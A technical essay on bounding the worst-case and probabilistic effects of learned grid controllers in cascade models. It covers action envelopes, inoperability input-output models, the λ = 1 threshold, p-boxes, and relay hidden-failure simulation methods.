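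These limits apply to analyzing the controller and the plant together. Sasaki and colleagues note that tools can analyze some larger networks in isolation, and computing an envelope requires only the network. A modeler may therefore be able to bound a grid controller's actions even if nobody can compute the grid's reachable set. The owner can also make the analysis easier during training. In a robot navigation task, one tool took 412 seconds to analyze a network trained on single points and 2.3 seconds to analyze one trained on sets of inputs.

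### How an envelope enters a system model

The simplest form of envelope is a table that gives the permitted range of actions for each region of states. For the regional load-shedding controller, it might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Region of states | Load the controller may shed in one step |
| --- | --- |
| All lines in service, loadings up to 100% | None |
| One line out, loadings up to 120% | 0 to 10% |
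| Up to two lines out, loadings up to 160% | 0 to 15% |
| Any other state | 0 to 30%, all that its switches can disconnect |

At each step, the system model finds the first row that matches the current state and reads the range of actions in that row. The search for the worst outcome has to cover the whole range, because trying random actions from it doesn't give an upper bound on how bad the outcome can be.

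Lin and colleagues' method for networks uses a fine table of this kind, with the lowest and highest steering command for every combination of 100 values of each of the rover's three state variables and 100 values of time. Its 100 million entries took about 30 minutes to compute on one graphics processor. A power grid has too many line loadings for so fine a table, so the modeler has to use broad regions, and the ranges will be wider.

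A function can be tighter than a table. Ajeyemi, Jafarpour and Dall'Anese (2025), in *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers*, use existing tools that bound a network's output between two parallel linear functions of its input, valid throughout a stated box. For the small network above, such bounds are

0.5x ≤ u ≤ 0.5x + 0.25, for x between 0 and 1.

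At any given overload, this range is 0.25 wide, half the width of the best single table entry for the whole region. The system model can evaluate the two lines directly at each step.

Ajeyemi and colleagues also show how to bound a controller that solves an optimization problem at every moment. They train a network to imitate the controller, compute reachable sets with the network, and enlarge those sets to allow for the difference between the network and the controller. The same method could produce an envelope from a surrogate, but only if the surrogate's error has a guaranteed limit, which the agreement rates from testing a decision tree don't provide.

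Many grid controllers choose from a list of actions instead of setting a number. The network scores each action, and the controller takes the one with the highest score. The envelope is then a shorter list of actions. An action can be removed for a region if its highest possible score there is below the lowest possible score of some other action. One tool in the competition used score bounds this way to check that an aircraft collision-avoidance system could give only one instruction at each step. This method does not shorten the list for a policy that picks actions at random according to its probabilities, because every action has a nonzero probability unless the device discards unlikely ones.

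Computing any of these bounds requires the network's weights. An owner who wants to keep the weights private could compute the table and share only that, which would reveal much less about the controller than the network itself. The modeler would have to specify the regions in advance, including the outages and loadings that a cascade might produce.

### What the guarantee depends on

In *Closing the Loop* (2026), the definition of a system includes its starting states, equations, possible disturbances, controller, time step and number of steps. A proof applies only to the system as defined, and a small change to the definition can reverse the result. In the competition's single-pendulum task, three tools proved that a controller updating its action every 0.05 seconds meets its requirement. The fourth tool assumed that the controller acts continuously and found a case where it fails the requirement.

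The equations are also a model of the plant. Zhang and Xu represent the plant by a trained network, so their reachable sets are exact for that network but may miss states of the physical system. Xie and Alanwar prove their results for equations that advance in fixed steps, and note that continuous motion requires an additional error term. A grid's equations also depend on which lines are in service, so a reachable set computed for the full grid does not apply after an outage unless the analysis included that outage.

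An envelope for the controller's actions can be computed from the network's weights and the range of its inputs, without equations for the grid. If a line trips, the envelope still holds as long as all the inputs stay within the analyzed range. It also assumes fixed weights, so a controller that keeps learning needs either a new analysis after each update or one that covers every set of weights it might reach.

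The range of inputs has to allow for measurement errors. Lin and colleagues analyzed a taxiing aircraft that uses camera images to follow the center of a runway, and used a set of test images to set limits on its measurement errors. They could guarantee that the aircraft stayed on the runway when the limits covered 99.68% of the observed errors, but not when they covered 99.7%. In a cascade, failed sensors could easily produce larger errors than any in the test data.

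Akinwande and colleagues use "operating domain" for the region an analysis covers, and assume it contains the states where the system is expected to remain. A cascade is likely to push the system outside that domain.

### When a cascade leaves the analyzed set

Once the state is outside every analyzed region, the controller's actions are bounded only by the physical limits of its actuators, the devices that carry out its commands. The last row of the load-shedding table gives one such limit. A controller wired to switches for 30% of regional demand can't disconnect more than that, whatever its network computes. A generator can't change its output faster than its equipment allows, and a learned pump controller in a water network can choose only speeds between zero and the pump's maximum. A controller that rearranges substations could take any action on its list, including any of the 219 available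 to the 14-bus controller that was distilled into a decision tree.

At each step, the simulation has to check whether the state is still inside an analyzed region and, if it isn't, switch to the hardware limits. Keeping the last valid range would make the result look like a guarantee when it isn't one. The modeler can also record the step at which each simulated cascade leaves the analyzed regions to see which outages to add to the analysis.

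The device's software can provide a tighter bound than the hardware. If it clips every input to a fixed range before passing it to the network, an analysis of that range covers the controller's action in every state of the grid, even late in a cascade. The load-shedding policy from the earlier examples, with its input clipped at 1.1, can never shed more than 40% in one step. The software must also clip the values it substitutes for missing readings.

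This limits each action but not the total across steps. If the line stays overloaded and the policy sheds 40% of the remaining load at each of five steps, the district loses 92% of its load while the controller stays within its envelope.

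## What worst-case bounds do to estimates of cascades across sectors

A regional model may contain dozens of learned controllers in several sectors, and each controller has its own envelope. To bound the total loss, the modeler has to combine these envelopes. The simplest way is to let every controller take any action in its envelope, whatever the others do, and to use the worst result in one sector as an input to the next.

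Combining worst-case bounds across sectors may make the estimate useless, because the combination includes the case in which every controller behaves in the worst possible way at the same moment, even if no real state of the region would cause that. The overestimate may also compound from sector to sector. Suppose each sector passes on between 30% and 60% of its loss to the next, depending on what the controllers do. The upper bound is twice the lower one after one link and eight times the lower one after three, when a complete failure of the first sector causes a loss of between 2.7% and 21.6% in the last.

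### Two sectors that depend on each other

The inoperability input-output model is a simple way to test this objection. Haimes and Jiang introduced it in 2001, in *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures*, by adapting equations that economists use for trade between industries. A sector's inoperability, q, is the fraction of its planned output that it fails to deliver. Barker and Santos, in *Measuring the Efficacy of Inventory with a Dynamic Input-Output Model*, give the equation as

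q = A\*q + c, with the solution q = (I − A\*)⁻¹c.

q and c are lists with one number for each sector, and I is the identity matrix. Each entry in the dependency table A\* gives the inoperability that the column's sector adds to the row's sector. Barker and Santos use c for a fall in customers' demand, but *Fuzzy Consensus and Synchronization* (2011) uses it for inoperability with an outside cause, such as an attack. In the example below, c is the direct loss in each sector, including any loss the sector's own controller causes.

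Suppose electricity depends on water by 0.2, because power stations need cooling, and water depends on electricity by 0.6, because pumps need power. The figures are invented. The equations are

electricity = 0.2 × water + direct loss of electricity

water = 0.6 × electricity + direct loss of water.

If the controllers behave as expected, the direct losses are 0.10 for electricity and 0.05 for water. The power shortage then adds 0.06 to the loss of water, and the water shortage adds 0.01 to the loss of electricity. These additions cause further losses until both totals settle at 0.125. The envelopes, however, allow direct losses of up to 0.40 for electricity and 0.30 for water.

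| Controllers at their worst | Direct losses (electricity, water) | Total loss of electricity | Total loss of water |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.10, 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Electricity only | 0.40, 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Water only | 0.10, 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Both | 0.40, 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

With both controllers at their worst, the direct losses are four and six times their expected values, and the total losses are 4.2 and 4.9 times theirs. When the dependencies are fixed, each total is a weighted sum of the direct losses, so its ratio must lie between four and six, even if more sectors are added. The bound is pessimistic because it assumes the worst of both controllers, but the dependencies do not compound the excess.

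Uncertainty about the controllers multiplies across sectors if they also affect how much the sectors depend on each other. A learned pump controller allocates limited power, so its behavior may determine whether water's dependence on electricity is 0.6 or 0.9. Suppose that dependence can reach 0.9 and electricity's dependence on water can reach 0.5. With the worst direct losses, the equations give a total loss of 1.0 for electricity and 1.2 for water. No sector can lose more than its entire output, or 1.0, so the bound shows only that both sectors might fail completely, which the modeler already knew.

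Dependencies can also grow with the size of the loss. *Dynamic Inoperability Input Output Modeling of a System of Systems* (2025) gives each dependency a different value for each range of inoperability in the sector it starts from. If water's dependence on electricity is 0.6 for electricity losses up to 0.3 and 0.9 for larger losses, the expected totals in the example stay at 0.125, but the worst case rises to 0.56 for electricity and 0.80 for water. The worst-case loss of water is 6.4 times its expected value, although neither direct loss is more than six times its expected value.

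Analysts have used bounds in multi-sector models before. Barker and Rocco (2011), in *Evaluating Uncertainty in Risk-Based Interdependency Modeling with Interval Arithmetic*, applied intervals to the inoperability model for cases where analysts know a quantity's limits but not its probabilities. They treated quantities such as the strength of the dependencies and the direct effects of a disruption as uncertain, and used the results to compare ways of preparing for one. They did not study learned controllers, and there seems to be no published multi-sector study that uses envelopes for them.

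Any bound from this model is also subject to the model's own errors. Oosterhaven (2017), in *On the limited usability of the inoperability IO model*, argues that the model tends to overestimate the effects it covers, omits some negative effects and neglects most of the positive ones. Barker and Santos accept that the model may miss some of the complexity of infrastructure dependencies, but value it because it is easy to interpret and a large amount of economic data is available. The total of 0.61 is therefore a bound only within the model, and the true worst case could be higher or lower.

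### The threshold at λ = 1

For models that count failures, an envelope can become useless much more suddenly. Suppose a controller's envelope allows any propagation ratio λ between 0.4 and 1.1. At λ = 0.4, a cascade that starts with one failure has an expected size of 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 failures. Once λ reaches 1, the expected size is infinite. On a grid with 5,000 lines, the upper bound on the expected size is then 5,000, meaning that every line fails.

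Narrowing the envelope may not lower the bound. If further analysis lowers the envelope's upper end from 1.1 to 1.05, the bound is still 5,000. At 0.95 the bound falls to 20, and at 0.9 it falls to 10. A modeler could therefore spend months narrowing the envelope without changing the bound, then reduce the bound 250-fold by lowering the upper end slightly further.

According to *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020), the probability of very large cascades in a simple branching process falls off exponentially with size when λ is below the threshold of 1. At 1, cascade sizes follow a power law, which makes large cascades much more common. Above 1, there is also a separate group of cascades that break up the whole network. An envelope for λ from 0.4 to 1.1 covers all three cases.

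Connections between sectors make the threshold easier to cross. Suppose each power failure causes 0.6 further power failures on average, and each water failure causes 0.5 further water failures. A modeler who studies the sectors separately would conclude that cascades die out in both. But if each failure also causes 0.5 failures in the other sector, the largest eigenvalue of the table of these averages, which plays the role of λ, is 1.05. If each failure causes only 0.3 failures in the other sector, the eigenvalue is 0.85. Bounds below 1 for each sector therefore don't guarantee that the combined system is below the threshold.

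Qi and colleagues found a similar effect within one sector, in simulated cascades on a 118-bus grid. The propagation ratio was 0.45 for line outages alone and 0.48 for lost load alone, but 0.55 when they analyzed the two together. They conclude that studying only one type of outage underestimates how far failures spread.

Above the threshold, a bound on λ, the average number of failures that each failure causes, can still be informative if the modeler also assumes how that number is distributed. Qi and colleagues assume a Poisson distribution. At λ = 1.1, about 82% of cascades that start with one failure would then die out. Even if all the others disabled all 5,000 lines in the grid, the expected size would be about 890 lines. But an envelope for λ limits only the average. If a controller's actions caused every failure to lead to exactly one more, λ would be only 1, yet every cascade would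 continue until the whole grid had failed.

The modeler can also bound the number of failures over a limited period. At λ = 1.1, the expected number of failures up to the tenth generation is 18.5. This figure is useful if operators can be relied on to stop the cascade by then, but it does not include the later failures that could occur if they cannot.

### When checking the ends is enough

An envelope usually contains infinitely many actions, so the modeler needs a way to find the worst one. This is easy in the two-sector example because all the dependencies are positive, so a larger direct loss in either sector always means a larger total loss in both. One calculation with every direct loss at its upper end gives the worst case, and another with every direct loss at its lower end gives the best.

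If the total always rises or always falls with each controller's action, but the modeler doesn't know which, the worst case still has each action at one end of its range. With 20 controllers, there are about a million combinations to check.

This shortcut fails when a moderate action can be worse than either extreme. This can happen with load shedding, which relieves overloaded lines but also counts as damage. Suppose a line carries 160% of its rating, and the controller can shed between 0 and 50% of a district's 400 MW. As in the earlier examples, the line's current falls in proportion to the load. If the line stays above its rating, it trips and causes the loss of 300 MW elsewhere.

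| Share of load shed | Load shed | Line loading afterward | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 MW | 160% | 300 MW |
| 37% | 148 MW | 101% | 448 MW |
| 38% | 152 MW | 99% | 152 MW |
| 50% | 200 MW | 80% | 200 MW |

A modeler who checked only the two ends would report a worst case of 300 MW. The true worst case is just under 450 MW, which occurs when the controller sheds almost enough load to save the line. Worst-case analysis normally overestimates cascades, but checking only the ends underestimates this one, and the modeler might mistake the result for a guaranteed bound.

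Splitting the envelope at 37.5%, where the line becomes safe, solves the problem because shedding more always means losing more within each part, so checking the upper end of each is enough. In a real grid, however, each line has its own splitting point, which moves whenever another line trips. Interval arithmetic avoids searching for these points by bounding the shed load and the loss elsewhere separately, at 200 and 300 MW, and adding them. The resulting bound of 500 MW is safe but too high, because the line doesn't trip when the controller sheds 200 MW. *Sensitivity in Risk Analyses with Uncertain Numbers* (Ferson and Tucker, 2006) explains that the tightest bound is often hard to compute when an uncertain quantity enters a calculation more than once.

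The choice of system model can hide this problem completely. Each entry in the tables that Qi and colleagues estimate is an expected number of further failures, so it can't be negative. Their entry for line outages caused by a unit of lost load is only 0.0018. If load shedding prevents outages, such a table can show this only indirectly, as fewer outages caused by other outages. The dependencies in the two-sector example are also positive, so a loss there can't reduce other losses either.

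### Ways to tighten the bound

One remedy is to limit how many controllers can be at their worst simultaneously. Bertsimas and Sim proposed such a limit for optimization under uncertainty in 2004, and other researchers call it an uncertainty budget. With a budget of one controller in the two-sector example, the worst loss falls from 0.52 to 0.47 for electricity and from 0.61 to 0.41 for water. The improvement is small for electricity because most of its worst-case loss comes from its own controller. The two new values come from different cases, so they can't occur together.

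Budgets are easy to apply when the model is linear. The electricity controller can add at most 0.20 to the loss of water, and the water controller at most 0.28, so with a budget of one the modeler adds 0.28 to the expected loss of 0.125. With 20 controllers and a budget of three, the modeler can rank the 20 contributions and add the three largest instead of trying all 1,140 groups of three. If one controller's action changes the effect of another's, the modeler has to examine the groups.

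A budget that caps how many controllers can misbehave at once assumes that they seldom misbehave together. If each of 20 controllers misbehaved independently in 5% of disturbances, more than three would misbehave at once in only 1.6% of disturbances. But several utilities may buy the same trained network, and a single storm may push all the copies into unfamiliar states. In the extreme case, all 20 would misbehave together in 5% of disturbances, exceeding a budget of three each time. Setting a budget therefore requires evidence about what the controllers have in common, such as their vendor, training data and sensors.

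Another remedy is to use narrower envelopes for frequent states, instead of applying the hardware limits everywhere. Suppose this leads to the following invented bounds for the loss of water:

| Disturbance | Share of all disturbances | Loss of water |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 90% | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| Medium | 9% | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| Large | 1% | 0.20 to 0.61 |

The expected loss is then between 0.056 and 0.123. Using the upper limit of 0.61 for every disturbance would have given an upper bound of 0.61 on the expected loss. The bound on the worst single event has not improved, because it comes from the large disturbances. The narrower range also assumes that the shares of small and large disturbances are right. A utility's records may give a good estimate for small disturbances, but large ones are rare, and a changing climate or a new power station could make the old frequencies misleading.

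The table also defines a probability box, or p-box, which combines known frequencies with unknown behavior. A p-box is a pair of curves that give the lowest and highest possible probabilities that the loss stays below each level. In the example, the probability of losing more than a quarter of the water is between 0 and 10%, because medium and large disturbances might or might not cause such a loss. The probability of losing more than half is at most 1%.

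In *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures*, Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues (2003) distinguish variability, such as differences in the weather, from ignorance, which further study could reduce. A p-box treats the disturbances as variable and the controller's behavior as unknown, so the modeler doesn't have to invent a probability for each action. The frequencies of the disturbances can be uncertain too. If large disturbances might make up as much as 3% of the total, with correspondingly fewer small ones, the upper bound on the expected loss rises from 0.123 to 0.133.

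When several p-boxes enter one calculation, the result depends on whether the quantities vary together. Ferson and Tucker added two uncertain quantities and found that the area between the sum's bounding curves was 2.12 when they assumed independence and 3.05 when they assumed nothing about the relationship. A modeler who assumes that water and electricity disturbances are independent would get bounds too narrow for a storm that damages both systems.

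Ferson and Tucker also warn that the guarantee holds only if the model's calculations are known explicitly. Compiled programs in a co-simulation don't meet this condition, and sampling their inputs gives only approximate bounds. The guaranteed methods are therefore easiest to use in simple models, such as the inoperability model, which represent the physical system least accurately.

### What a pessimistic bound can settle

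A loose bound is enough when it stays below the loss a region can tolerate. If a city can cope for a day without two-thirds of its water, the worst case of 0.61 is tolerable, provided the envelopes and the model are correct, and nobody has to estimate how often the controllers misbehave. Ferson and Tucker make this argument for risk analysis in general, and report that results with clear implications are "surprisingly common" even when the inputs are very uncertain.

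If the city can cope with losing at most half its water, the bound of 0.61 doesn't prove that the controllers are safe. It doesn't prove that they are dangerous either, because the worst case may never occur. With a budget of one misbehaving controller, the bound is 0.41, so the decision depends on whether both controllers can misbehave in the same event. This is a much narrower question than how each of them acts in every unfamiliar state.

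A loose bound can also help a modeler decide which controller to study. In a method they call pinching, Ferson and Tucker replace one uncertain input at a time with a precise value and measure how much the uncertainty in the result shrinks. In the two-sector example, if a study established that the electricity controller always behaves as expected, the worst loss of electricity would fall from 0.52 to 0.18 and that of water from 0.61 to 0.41. The same finding for the water controller would lower the worst loss of electricity to 0.47 and that of water to 0.33. A modeler concerned about electricity would therefore gain more from studying the electricity controller first, and one concerned about water would gain more from starting with the water controller.

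Pinching can also show how much it helps to know how two quantities are related. When Ferson and Tucker started with no assumption about the relationship between two quantities, learning that they were independent reduced the area between the curves by 30.5%, nearly as much as the 32.8% reduction from learning the exact distribution of either one. For two learned controllers, finding out whether they share a network or a sensor may therefore tighten the bound about as much as studying one of them in detail, and would probably take much less work.

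## Giving misbehavior a probability, as blackout models do for protection relays

To calculate an expected loss or a distribution of cascade sizes, a modeler has to estimate how often a controller takes a wrong action, which a worst-case bound doesn't require. Power engineers have worked on this problem for protection relays since the 1990s. Their blackout models give each relay a small probability of acting wrongly when something nearby fails, then simulate many cascades with random draws. A modeler could treat a learned controller the same way, for example by adding random wrong actions to a surrogate or by assigning probabilities to the actions inside an envelope.

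### Defects that appear when a neighbor fails

A protection relay monitors a power line and trips (disconnects) it when the line has a fault, such as a short circuit through a fallen tree. The relay can go wrong in only a few ways. The *2025 Misoperation Assessment* by ReliabilityFirst, one of the bodies that monitor grid reliability in North America, lists failing to trip, tripping late, and tripping when no trip was required.

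Unnecessary trips are by far the most common of these errors, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS*. This is partly deliberate. Relay designs favor disconnecting every faulty line, even if that makes the whole grid somewhat less secure, as *Computer Simulation of Cascading Disturbances in Electric Power Systems* (Thorp and Wang, 2001) explains. A missed trip is usually worse for the equipment, because the fault continues until more distant relays clear it. In the western grid, six of the 53 errors in the last quarter of 2025 were missed or slow trips during a fault, according to WECC's *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026).

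A hidden failure is a defect in a protection device that goes unnoticed until a nearby disturbance exposes it. For example, a technician might set a relay's current threshold too low. The relay works for years because the line's current never gets that high. Then a neighboring line trips, its power moves to this line, and the relay disconnects it, even though the line is healthy and the grid needs it. *Expose hidden failures to prevent cascading outages* (1996) lists nearby faults, overloads and reversed power flows as typical triggers. Each type of hidden failure has a region of vulnerability, the area where an abnormal state can expose it. *Analysis of power system disturbances due to relay hidden failures* (1994) found that the reach of this region depends largely on the relay's settings.

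A learned controller can fail in a similar way. It may work well for years in normal operation, then take a wrong action when a failure elsewhere puts the system in a state outside the controller's training distribution.

The contribution of relays to blackouts is hard to quantify. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's main grids, collects reports on large disturbances. *Expose hidden failures to prevent cascading outages* found that relays played some part in 75% of the major disturbances between 1984 and 1988. Chen, Thorp and Dobson (2005), in *Cascading dynamics and mitigation assessment in power system disturbances*, put the share at more than 70% over a long period, but note that the relays did not necessarily start the disturbances. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) reports relay errors in 46 of 70 transmission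 events in 2023 and 34 of 60 in 2024.

None of these figures shows that relays caused the blackouts. Relays operate in almost every line fault, so some of these disturbances might have been just as large without a relay error. The older figures may include relays that worked correctly, so they aren't directly comparable with the recent ones.

### How the 2005 model works

Chen and colleagues' simulation starts with every line in service and proceeds as follows:

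1. Disconnect one line at random.
2. Recalculate the power flows, using a linear approximation that ignores losses and voltage changes.
3. Disconnect any line whose flow exceeds its limit.
4. If no line exceeds its limit, find all the lines that share a bus with the last line to trip. Their relays are now exposed.
5. Decide at random whether an exposed relay trips its line wrongly. Only one line may trip at a time, so if several would, choose the one with the highest probability.
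6. After every third trip, and whenever the grid splits, adjust the generators and shed the least load that brings all flows within their limits.
7. Repeat until no more lines trip, then record the lost load, the sequence of outages and its probability.

The probability in step 5 is 0.01 while the line's flow is below its limit. Above the limit, it rises linearly, reaching 1 at 1.4 times the limit, so it is about 0.5 at 1.2 times the limit. The published description doesn't explain how this increase fits with step 3, which should already have removed any line above its limit.

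If an exposed relay doesn't trip, its probability of a wrong trip falls to zero for the rest of the cascade, because a defective relay would most likely have tripped at its first exposure. This rule makes the simulated cascade spread outward to lines it has not yet reached, a pattern Chen and colleagues also see in records of real disturbances.

They had no direct measurement of the 0.01. They adjusted the probability, p, until the simulated blackout sizes resembled the historical ones, which gave a value of roughly that order, and then checked it with a short calculation. A typical major disturbance involves four or five hidden failures, so its probability is about p⁵. The western grid had about 150 disturbances in 16 years. If a cascade could begin in any of the 60 cycles of alternating current per second, the probability of a disturbance per cycle is about 5 × 10⁻⁹. Taking the fifth root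 gives a p of about 0.02.

The check is weak because its result depends on how many chances a cascade has to start. With one chance per hour instead of 60 per second, the same calculation gives a p of about 0.25. Matching the historical sizes is better evidence, but the modeler can't then use the same record to validate the model.

### Simulating rare cascades

Large cascades are so rare that most runs of a direct simulation don't produce one. Bae and Thorp's *An Importance Sampling Application* (1998) estimates that it takes about 100/ρ runs to estimate a probability ρ to within 20% with 95% confidence. An event with a probability of one in a million would therefore need about 100 million runs.

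They instead used importance sampling, which makes errors more frequent in the simulation and then corrects for this. Suppose a cascade exposes seven relays, and three of them trip wrongly. With p = 0.01, this sequence has a probability of

p³(1 − p)⁴ = 9.6 × 10⁻⁷.

If the simulation gives each relay a probability of 1/2, the same sequence occurs in one run out of 128. Each time it occurs, the program records the ratio of the true probability to the simulated one, here about 0.00012, instead of 1. The average of these records over all runs is an unbiased estimate of the true probability.

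The modeler can also reuse the runs to check how sensitive the result is to p, by recalculating the ratios for another value. Doubling p to 0.02 makes the sequence with three wrong trips almost eight times as likely, and one with five about 30 times as likely. Uncertainty of a factor of two in p therefore leads to much greater uncertainty in the probability of a long cascade.

Thorp and Wang made the search more efficient by trying to simulate each important sequence only once. Importance sampling simulates the same sequence many times, which is unnecessary because its probability can be calculated directly from the relay curves. On a 3,000-bus model of the New York grid, they used 256 processors to simulate 41,053 blackouts that each lost more than 10 MW. They then ranked the relays by the expected loss from the blackouts each took part in. A modeler could rank learned controllers in the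 same way to decide which one to study first.

### What fewer relay errors changed

Chen and colleagues compared relay error probabilities of 0.02 and 0.005 on a 179-bus model of the western grid. With the lower probability, large blackouts were rarer and their likelihood fell more steeply with size, but the decline still followed a power law rather than a much faster exponential. With an exponent of −1, a blackout ten times as large is a tenth as likely, and with an exponent of −2 it is a hundredth as likely.

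Other changes had larger effects. When generators had 20% of their output in reserve, the decline became closer to exponential. On a 118-bus grid, the decline was also closer to exponential when lines carried an average of 65% of their limits rather than 79%. Correcting overloads after every trip, instead of after every fourth, reduced the expected loss by almost 60%.

A system model that assumes perfect controllers can therefore still produce large cascades when the grid is heavily loaded. The result on the timing of corrections may matter more for a learned controller, since correcting overloads is often its job. A controller that acts on only one of every four trips would raise the expected loss about 2.5-fold, compared with one that acts on every trip. This estimate is rough, because the simulation uses the best available corrections and a learned controller may not. Chen and colleagues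 also caution that their simplified model shows general patterns rather than accurate quantities.

### How often relays fail today

NERC counted 1,085 misoperations among 19,370 protection system operations in 2024, or 5.6%, compared with 6.4% in 2020. Rates also vary by region. In Texas the rate rose from 4.6% in 2024 to 6.0% in 2025, according to Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026). In the West, WECC reported 4.3% for the last quarter of 2025. In the Midwest the rate was nearly 6% in 2024, and Bernhagen, in *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*, projected a similar rate for 2025.

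These percentages shouldn't replace the 0.01 in Chen and colleagues' model, because they are errors per operation and the model uses errors per exposure. A relay that correctly stays closed when its neighbor trips counts as an exposure, but not as an operation. In an illustration by Bae and Thorp, one tripped line exposes four others. If every operation likewise created four exposures, and every misoperation came from one of them, the 2024 figures would give a rough estimate of 1,085/(4 × 19,370), or 1.4% per exposure. The true value is probably lower, because many misoperations (about half in the northeast, according to NERC) don't involve a fault.

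Averages also hide differences between lines. In ReliabilityFirst's area, annual error rates between 2020 and 2024 ranged from 4.4% to 9.7% on 138 kV lines and from about 12% to 30% on 500 and 765 kV lines, though the higher-voltage lines had few operations. A single probability for all relays would miss this difference, and one for all learned controllers might be even less accurate.

### Adapting the method to a learned controller

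A wrong trip is easy to define for a relay, but with a learned controller the modeler first has to decide what counts as misbehavior. One option is to try every available action in a detailed simulator and count the controller's choice as wrong if it loses at least 20 MW more than the best one. This threshold is arbitrary, and changing it would change the probability.

The modeler then needs a measure of how far a state lies from the training data. This could be the number of extra lines out, the distance to the most similar training state, or the disagreement among several policies trained for the same task. The simplest measure for the regional load-shedding controller is line loading, which never exceeded 120% in training. Suppose the misbehavior probability is 0.01 up to 120% and then rises linearly to 1 at 200%. At 160%, it would be about 0.5.

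The remaining input is a distribution over wrong actions. In the earlier case, a line carries 160% of its rating, and the controller can shed up to half of a district's 400 MW. Shedding 38%, or 152 MW, saves the line. If the controller sheds too little, the line trips and another 300 MW is lost. The shares in this table are invented.

| Wrong action | Share of wrong actions | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
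| Shed nothing | 60% | 300 MW |
| Shed 20% of the load | 30% | 380 MW |
| Shed 50% of the load | 10% | 200 MW |

A wrong action then loses 314 MW on average, and the expected loss at 160% is about 234 MW. The next table shows how much this depends on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Expected loss |
| --- | --- |
| Misbehavior probability stays at 0.01 | 154 MW |
| It reaches 1 at 300% loading instead of 200% | 189 MW |
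| It reaches 1 at 200%, and the wrong actions are as above | 234 MW |
| As above, but every wrong action sheds 50% | 176 MW |
| As above, but every wrong action sheds 37% | 301 MW |

The physical model is the same in every row. A probability measured in normal operation gives the lowest estimate, so a modeler who uses it to simulate a cascade will probably underestimate the damage. A curve that rises too steeply will probably lead to an overestimate.

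Drawing wrong actions uniformly from all the controller's possible actions is simple but probably unrealistic. The network that Dmitruka and Freivalds distilled mostly chose two of its 219 actions under stress, and such a network may well repeat one of its most frequent actions in an unfamiliar state. Modelers who can query the network should therefore record what it does in unfamiliar states and draw wrong actions from those records.

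The modeler also has to choose how long misbehavior lasts. Suppose the propagation ratio λ is 0.6 when the controller works and 0.9 when it misbehaves, and the misbehavior probability is 0.5. If the simulation makes a new draw for every failure, λ averages 0.75, and a cascade that starts with one failure has an expected size of 4. If a single draw applies to the whole cascade, half the cascades have an expected size of 2.5 and half have 10, for an average of 6.25.

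The single draw is often more realistic. A network that always takes its highest-scoring action will repeat an error if the state recurs, and it will often act similarly in similar states. Frequent new draws would then make the estimate too low. Relays can also repeat an error, and ReliabilityFirst warns of this when utilities quickly restore power to equipment without finding the cause.

Chen and colleagues drop the probability of misbehavior to zero after the first exposure. This rule does not suit a learned controller, because a correct action at 130% loading is little evidence about its action at 160%. Their rule for exposure also needs to change, because a relay is exposed when a line next to it trips, but a controller that reads every line in a region can meet an unfamiliar state after any outage there. If the controller has an independent 0.01 probability of misbehaving at each of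 ten steps, the probability of at least one wrong action is almost 10%.

### Evidence for the probability

Engineers have decades of records on relays, and NERC's data include more than 19,000 relay operations for 2024 alone. A learned controller may have no field record in a cascade, and retraining it makes any existing record less relevant. Simulated tests can help by bounding the error rate. As in the test of a surrogate, 300 independent cascades without an error would put the upper bound at about 1%, but the test must be repeated with another 300 cascades at each distance from the training data.

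In the experiment by de Jong and colleagues, failures rose from about 7% of days to between 12 and 16% when the outages were missing from training. This gives some idea of how the probability might start to rise, but not of its value by the fifth or tenth outage in a cascade, where a modeler needs the curve most. The failure rates also can't be used directly as probabilities for single decisions, because they are per day and may include days when no action could have saved the grid.

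A modeler who has a learned controller's trained network can calculate its action in any state, whereas a relay may have a wiring mistake that nobody has found. Running the network inside the simulation makes it unnecessary to draw misbehavior at random, provided the network's inputs are right. A misbehavior probability is more useful when the owner won't share the network, when failed sensors make its inputs uncertain, or when the owner will retrain it before the period the simulation covers. The probability then represents the modeler's lack of knowledge, even if the controller is deterministic.

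### Copies that fail together

In Bae and Thorp's illustration, four exposed relays all trip wrongly with probability p⁴, which assumes that their errors are independent. With p = 0.01, that probability is 10⁻⁸. But if four substations run copies of the same policy and all four copies receive the same observation, either all four act correctly or all four fail. The probability that all four fail is then 10⁻², a million times higher.

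Even if only a tenth of the misbehavior comes from a weakness shared by all four copies, the probability that they fail together is about 0.001, which is 100,000 times what it would be if they failed independently.

The average loss can be the same whether controllers fail independently or together. If each failure causes a loss of 50 MW and the losses add up, four controllers have an expected loss of 2 MW either way, but the probability of losing 200 MW is 10⁻⁸ if they fail independently and 10⁻² if they always fail together. In a cascade, simultaneous failures may also cause further outages that no single failure would cause, which raises the average too. Assuming independence therefore usually makes the cascade estimate too low, especially for the largest cascades.

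Independence is a questionable assumption even for conventional equipment, which also has shared weaknesses. ReliabilityFirst describes a design limitation in the digital relays that protect some capacitor banks, which help to support voltage. NERC attributes 26% of the misoperations in 2024 to incorrect settings, and a utility that copies a wrong setting to many relays gives them all the same defect. Texas RE describes how the failure of a lightning arrestor on one transmission line in Virginia led to the sudden loss of about 1,500 MW of demand from data centers. It also warns of common-mode failures, in which many devices fail for the same reason, as more large computing sites connect to the grid.

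Copies of a policy rarely receive exactly the same observation, because each reads its own local measurements. How often they fail together depends on how similar their states are, and a region-wide voltage drop could make those states very similar.

A modeler can represent copies of a network failing together by randomly drawing misbehavior for each trained network instead of for each device. The possible states are divided into bands by their distance from the training data. At the start of each simulated cascade, the simulation draws whether the network misbehaves in each band, and every copy that enters a band uses that result until the cascade ends. This probably overstates how often copies fail together, because two states in the same band can be very different. Separate draws for each device probably understate it, so running the simulation both ways gives a useful range.

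Shared failures are also much easier to simulate. By Bae and Thorp's rule, estimating the probability that four controllers all fail would take about 10 billion direct simulation runs if they fail independently, but only about 10,000 if a single random draw decides whether all four fail.

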